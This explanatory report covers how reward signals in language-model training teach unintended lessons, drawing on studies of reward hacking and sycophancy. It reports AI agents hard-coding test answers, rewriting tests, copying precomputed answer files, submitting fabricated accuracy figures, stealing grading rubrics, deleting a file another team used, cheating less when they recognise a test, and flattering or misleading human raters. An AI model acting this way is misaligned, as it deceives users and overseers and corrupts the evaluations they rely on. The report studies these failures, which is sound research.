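# Reward signals that teach more than developers intended

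## What is a reward signal, and how can it teach more than intended?

A reward signal is a number that developers give to an AI model's output during training. Training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The number has to come from something measurable, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether users approve of a reply, or whether the model turned down a dangerous request. Each of these is a proxy, a stand-in for what the developers want, such as code that works or advice that helps.

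Models have often learned more from reward signals than their developers meant to teach. They have learned to game tests, flatter users, overstate what they achieved and refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A side lesson is an unintended behaviour or disposition that results from training on a reward. The best-known example is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

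### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of articles, code and conversations. *The persona selection model*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares a pretrained model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. Given a document laid out as a dialogue, the pretrained model can already fill in the assistant's lines, though crudely.

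Post-training turns a pretrained model into a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses written by people or existing models, without any reward. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all the model's reasoning and actions.

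For mathematics and code, a program can rate a response by checking the answer or running the tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe such verifiable rewards as the current standard. Nobody can run a test on a short story or a counselling session, so for these developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict judgements. It is typically trained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers can also have a language model grade responses against written criteria, or use thumbs-up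 and thumbs-down clicks from users.

In practice, developers add several reward signals together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes its rewards in unusual detail. On reasoning tasks, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A further reward equalled the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

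The update uses only the total reward. A response that gains a little on one component and loses a little on another can get the same total as one that does neither, so the weight given to each component matters as much as which components are included. OpenAI says the same about its own training, where the problem became public in April 2025, when a new reward based on user clicks helped push GPT-4o into flattering users.

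### One update by hand

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and the function is judged by running it on three test lists. The model makes four attempts.

| Rollout | What it wrote | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A real sorting function | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Code that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | A sorting function with a bug | 0 | −0.5 |
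| D | Code that crashes | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The last column shows each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean. This comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used to train DeepSeek's model and many since. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.5, which would turn +0.5 into +1. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division, but the signs of the advantages are the same either way.

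The update then adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(\text{token}_{i,t} \mid \text{everything before it})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token. The gradient, $\nabla \log \pi$, is the direction that would make that token more likely, and the advantage says how far to go and which way. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, spells out the effect: a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone.

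A and B have the same weight in this sum, so the update favours the stored answers exactly as much as the real function. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in a rollout gets identical credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. The line that sorts the list, the reasoning that led to it, and any opening pleasantries therefore all get +0.5.

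Their formula also reinforces a hack most strongly when honest attempts fail. If $k$ of $R$ rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of $1 - k/R$. On an easy task where every rollout passes, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On a task so hard that only the hard-coded attempt passes, that attempt's advantage is 0.75 in a group of four and about 0.94 in a group of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used.

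Whether a second reward would fix this depends on its size. If genuine solutions get a bonus of 1, the totals become 2, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The hard-coded rollout, B, still has an advantage of +0.25 because the failures pull the mean below its total, and the bonus would have to exceed 2 to make that advantage negative. A penalty of 1 on hard-coding works better here, because the totals become 1, 0, 0 and 0 and B's advantage drops to −0.25. Later in training, when every attempt passes, even a bonus of 1 would discourage hard-coding, since B would then have the lowest total in its group. Both the bonus and the penalty require some way to recognise hard-coding.

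The example does not apply to all RL training, for two reasons. First, only some methods, such as GRPO, give uniform credit, while *DRACO* gives separate credit to each step of a long task. Second, an update can strengthen only what the model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what RL selects for, argues that many current models probably finish training without learning certain hacks because no rollout contained them.

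### Three routes to a side lesson

In the simplest case, such as the hard-coded answers, the reward reinforces something unwanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a problem of compression. Let $r^*$ be what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ the reward they use. The reward is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as $r^*$ would. In the example, $r^*$ ranks A well above B, but the tests give them the same score. Each common kind of reward loses something different. Human preferences reduce many considerations to one number, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a checker of final answers doesn't assess how the model reached them.

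Scoring as well as the wanted behaviour is enough for a hack to spread, and often the hack scores higher. As *The behavioral selection model* points out, a model that only tries to pass correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests and produces whatever the reward model favours.

Even a reward that picks out exactly the right answers can strengthen habits that accompany them. On average, a habit that has no effect on success gains no advantage. Suppose the model has finished code that is certain to pass, and it closes with a remark that is cheerful half the time and dry half the time. Passing rollouts reinforce whichever remark they contain, so over enough rollouts the two gain equally and neither becomes more common. But real groups are small, and one batch may happen to contain more cheerful remarks. That makes them more common in the next batch, and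 nothing in the reward corrects the shift, though many developers add a separate penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. Habits that help slightly are reinforced more consistently, even if nobody wants them. And because the same parameters produce every token, reinforcing a habit in one place can change what the model does in others.

DeepSeek's early model DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have learned more than its reward was meant to teach. It was rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the many languages in pretraining. It also reports that a later reward for sticking to one language slightly reduced performance, which fits the idea that mixing was mildly useful but does not prove it.

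Baldo and colleagues saw habits spread much further. They trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' judgements. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. A second model, trained on human preferences between stories, came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. It is hard to say why "Okay" became common. The reward model may have scored the word itself more highly, or the word may have appeared in replies that were better for other reasons. Repeated patterns also appeared in the models' private reasoning, which is a clearer case of spillover because the reward models did not score it.

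Models also apply what they learned in training to situations they did not meet there, which is called generalisation. Developers normally want this, since they can't train a model on every request, but unintended lessons generalise too. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Its explanation is that post-training shapes a character, the Assistant, out of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. On this account, cheating is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the model infers the character's other traits from it.

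Anthropic is unsure how complete this explanation is, and spillover does not always happen. *The behavioral selection model* cites a model that pursues reward hacks when coding but behaves well in ordinary chat. In that essay's terms, RL strengthens whatever internal pattern led to the rewarded act. The patterns "special-case the tests when writing code" and "do whatever scores well" can both produce rollout B and earn the same +0.5. They lead to different behavior only in situations the training did not include.

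### The problem before language models

Economists and management scholars described this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in RL. Early in training, a high score usually means good work. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, and for these the score is a much less reliable sign of quality. The counselling model fits this description, since its reward-model score kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37.

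*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of an essay from the same year as Goodhart's, collects examples from organisations. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much, so new employees soon picked up the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr's table of common follies also includes companies that hope for candour but reward agreeing with the boss. This is close to what AI researchers now call sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

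OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example from machine learning, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) interprets the points as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make learning easier, and notes that such rewards can change which strategy is best. The agent made no mistake by circling, because that was the better strategy for earning points.

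OpenAI's researchers suggested learning from human demonstrations and adding a little human feedback. Both became routine in training chatbots, but human feedback also taught the chatbots things developers didn't intend.

### What "choice of target" can mean

The complaint that OpenAI chose the wrong target for the boat could refer to any of three choices, which need different remedies.

Developers choose a goal, which is what they want from the model. In the sorting example, the goal is a function that sorts any list. If they had wanted only to get past three tests, rollout B would be a success and there would be no side lesson to explain. Goals can also conflict. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and can have good reason to reward one while hoping for the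 other. Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another, because sometimes the rewarder is getting the behaviour it wanted all along and merely says otherwise.

They also choose a measure of that goal. In this example the measure is the three tests, though hidden tests on fresh lists would be better. Most of Kerr's cases are failures of measurement, and he puts "fascination with an 'objective' criterion" first among the causes. He thinks simple, quantifiable standards can succeed where the work is highly predictable but tend to displace the goal elsewhere.

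Finally, developers choose the training setting, meaning the prompts, the tasks and data, and the other rewards that go into the sum. This includes whether the model can see the tests and what it is instructed to do. The boundary between the setting and the measure is not perfectly sharp. For example, if developers reward passing tests and add a second reward for readable code, the second reward is part of the setting for the first, but it is also a measure of readability.

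The setting is easy to overlook because it can change what a model learns even when the goal and the measure stay the same. *The behavioral selection model* describes two fixes for a reward that favours disobeying instructions. Developers can change the reward to favour what they asked for, or change their training instructions to match what the reward favours. The second fix is inoculation prompting, which means training with an instruction that permits the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it once the instruction is removed. Anthropic tried this with its cheating model. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed a desire for world domination, although it still learned to cheat.

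## What did rewarding passed tests teach coding models?

Code suits RL because it either passes its tests or fails them. A computer can run the tests after every rollout, at little cost and without a human reviewer, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that training on such results assumes a pass faithfully represents the real objective. But a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

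Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a test suite can miss. They gave coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, 30 programming jobs. The smallest was a parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests tried joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test could put all three into one query. The written specification already required the combinations, so a sound program would pass both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

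$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Almost all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider on bigger jobs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on jobs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on jobs over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

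One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Other failures didn't involve cheating, such as features that worked alone but didn't share data. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which seems too broad. As Khalifa and colleagues argue, a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain ordinary mistakes. The gap is better read as a measure of what the visible tests left out. Training on those tests would mistakenly give the same reward to the memorised table and to a database broken by ordinary mistakes.

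### The recurring shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is hard-coding, also called special-casing, as in the sorting example. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found more inventive shortcuts. Some models returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Others wrote functions that count how often they have run and change their answer accordingly.

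A model with write access can alter the tests or the scoring script instead. It can also look for the answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log took about eight commands. The model used two commands to list the folder, where it noticed a file of precomputed answers not mentioned in the task, and copy the answers. Models can also retrieve published solutions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

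On longer tasks, models also skip work and make up the results. This was the most common shortcut in Thaman's benchmark, at 31% of cases. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented but plausible accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. Among cheating runs where Thaman could see the reasoning, 72% contained an explicit justification, often in terms of efficiency.

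### How often models cheat

Anyone can give models tasks and check whether they cheat, but showing that the reward taught them to cheat requires evidence about training.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) strongly supports the first claim. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models from several developers exploit bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this well, because the models showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

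Zhong and colleagues measured cheating without having to judge each case. They changed a test in existing coding tasks so that it contradicted the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that the right answer is 2, the altered test requires 3. They told models to put the specification first and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects with one altered expected result, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. It cheated 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other, which made the problem easier to notice. On short contest-style problems with one altered expected result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

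Models have cheated on tasks that can be completed honestly, as well as on impossible ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Rogero says the model tried various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

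Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. METR found in 2025 that such instructions made little difference, and cheating was more common when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts about validity lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had more success with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, using a prompt that listed forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the prompt than without it.

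| Test | Instruction | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 2025, in Rogero | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| METR 2025, in Rogero | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| METR 2025, in Rogero | "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% |
| Kouremetis, 22 models | Forbidden acts listed, failure threatened | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 on contest problems | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 92% | 1% |

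The improvement in the last row needs two qualifications. The loosest prompt in that experiment told the model to pass all the tests, so some of the original 92% reflects conflicting instructions. And on tasks from real software projects, similarly strict wording only lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues let models end those tasks by flagging them for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Apparently, much of the cheating happened because the set-up kept prompting models for another submission.

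### Did the reward teach them to?

To show what a reward teaches, researchers have to train a model on it and observe the result, because a high cheating rate alone doesn't reveal where the habit came from. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. This difference came from what the agents had read, with no reward or training in between.

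Khalifa and colleagues did this with a number puzzle. The player has to combine given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. In their version, the model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers also checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle, but did not use this second score in training. A rollout counts as cheating if it passes the test but fails this check.

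They first applied RL directly to eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Rewarding passed tests can therefore teach a model to cheat without showing it examples of cheating, but often doesn't.

The researchers then added a common preliminary step, supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. That model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so the cheats stayed in the training data. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples, about 1.2%, were cheats. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but most began exploiting the test within the first 100 steps of RL, and two did so at peak rates of 80–90%. Some stopped using correct methods they already had.

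In one of those two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither RL nor fine-tuning alone caused cheating. With both, the model cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition tested. The reward was the same in both runs, so for this model the rest of the training determined whether the flaw in the measure did any harm. This fits the point that an update can strengthen only what a model tries. A few examples were enough to get the model to try cheating, and the reward then made it cheat more often.

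The proportion of cheating examples also mattered. In a separate test on three smaller models, the researchers used 2,000 examples each time and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Cheating started later with 5% than with the higher shares, and in two of the three models it also levelled off at a lower rate. Susceptibility varied between models for reasons nobody has established. Llama3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data.

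The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, with up to three tests per exercise visible. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, a judge model identified 3% as cheats before any of the training and 38% after it. For a sister model specialised in code, the share rose from 4% to 41%. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after RL, which ties the increase to the RL stage. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human raters, so these percentages are imprecise. In the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to overwrite the test file, but the cheats on HumanEval consisted of hard-coded answers, so the training had apparently taught something broader than a single way to cheat.

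These are small models and a toy puzzle. The best comparison for large models comes from Thaman, who tested 13 on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly. Two of them, both from DeepSeek, share the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, cheated in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%) do not overlap. A difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two models completed similar shares of the tasks (78% and 81%).

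Thaman calls this an observational comparison because all of the two models' post-training differs. R1-Zero had more RL but lacked V3's fine-tuning on good examples, and the data can't show which mattered more. Other developers' models show the same pattern. The rate was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o against 11.8% for its reasoning model o3, and 0.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence, because Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as leaning more towards RL than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.0%) but has no training records to confirm it. The later model may simply have had more training against cheating.

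EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit in which RL produced cheating less readily than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

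The second claim therefore holds in a limited form. Rewarding passed tests has taught some models to cheat, and under certain conditions it can make a rare behaviour the usual one. It is harder to say how much of the cheating in commercial models comes from their rewards, because outsiders can't rerun the training with a different reward. Some evidence does come from inside the companies. Rogero reproduces reasoning from OpenAI models during training, including the words "Let's hack", and reports that Qwen's developers saw evidence that training reinforced cheating until they blocked it.

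### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero lists a Cursor report in which they generally did, except for the GPT family. Zhong and colleagues found the same general trend, except that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with the largest gaps among weaker models. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same software tasks.

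The studies disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. When a task is impossible, extra skill can help a model pass only by cheating. When a task is large but possible, extra skill makes honest success more likely. Zhao and colleagues also count ordinary mistakes in their gap, so weaker coding models would score worse on it even if they never cheated.

How hard a task is for a model seems to matter more than the model's ability alone. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions then took a median of 23 commands instead of 12. Cheating increased in all 13 models, for instance from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8%, a rise too small to be significant on its own. On linked tasks, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent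 couldn't check itself. A stronger model finds fewer tasks hard, but developers and users also give it harder ones. Difficulty also matters during training, because a hack earns its largest advantage when the honest attempts it is compared with fail.

Training can also affect cheating more than ability does. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of Thaman's standard tasks and never cheated, while o3 completed 87.9% and cheated in more than a tenth of runs.

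### Low scores in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on some tests than the companies' 2025 models did on earlier tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its definition of cheating goes beyond coding tests. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using. In December 2026, rates for individual models ranged from below 1% to above 60%.

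| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The leading models are therefore unlikely to have been trained on these tasks, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested.

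An experiment from November 2026 suggests that such recognition can strongly affect whether a model takes a shortcut. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice used a task with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

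This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The drop also has two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may hold back when it believes that someone is checking. Or it may treat the line as information about the job, since the makers of a benchmark that measures behaviour presumably don't want a high score obtained by a shortcut. Under either explanation, a benchmark that the model recognises as a test of its conduct will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

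The effect may not be rare. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic gave little indication of how Mythos 5.2 would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test, so nobody outside the company can correct the scores for this effect.

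The 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker is therefore best read as Fable 5.2's cheating rate on those scenarios. Its rate in ordinary work is unknown and possibly much higher. Multiplying the 4.1% by five, the ratio in peralice's experiment, would be a mistake, because Fable 5.2 may have recognised only some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. Rankings also differ between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on the tracker, but on a benchmark that peralice is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On a speed-optimisation task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part of the program the grader timed. No comparable experiment covers GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 0.8% could reflect real restraint, skill at recognising tests, or both.

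High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs, and if it recognised any of them as tests, that did not stop it from cheating.

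## What did rewarding user approval teach chatbots?

Most requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice about a family quarrel, have no automated tests for the reply, so developers ask people which replies they like. Approval is easy to collect for almost any request, but people can like a reply for reasons other than its quality.

### From a preference to a score

Approval becomes a reward in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a reward model fitted to raters' choices between pairs of replies. If raters pick one kind of reply over another 60% of the time, the logistic formula scores that kind about 0.4 points higher. The reward model learns this difference whatever the raters' reasons were.

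Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the chat window. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this feedback is free for developers and fits their commercial interest in satisfied users. Each click rates a single reply without comparing it to another. The click also comes from the person the model has just been talking to, whereas the model usually has no information about a paid rater.

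A rater comparing a correct answer with a wrong one will pick the correct one if she can check them. Otherwise, she has to go by signs of quality, such as a confident tone, a relevant quotation or a coherent argument. Correct answers often have these features, so her choices still carry some information about which answers are correct. But training on her choices rewards the features themselves, and a model can learn to produce them without getting the answer right.

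### When raters can't check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to solve programming problems. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple inputs.

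The researchers then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after RL. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
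| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

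In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the story experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models received none of the story. A model can still learn to sound right under those conditions, but it has little chance to learn which answers are right. The researchers repeated the training with a newer model and the general reward model, this time giving both the full story, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

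*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that they themselves hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. Hiding the story from the reward model is a reasonable way to imitate hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The story results therefore show an extreme case and are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

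The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness itself. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Even raters who could check an answer may prefer one that agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the standard early study of this, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants gave more positive feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it.

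To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

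Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and scored possible replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show how far an optimised reply can exploit the reward model, not how often raters meet such replies.

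Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is real but weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies most often tied on agreeableness. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

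The choice of raters also matters. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Developers who train on human preferences therefore still have to choose whose preferences to collect and what to ask.

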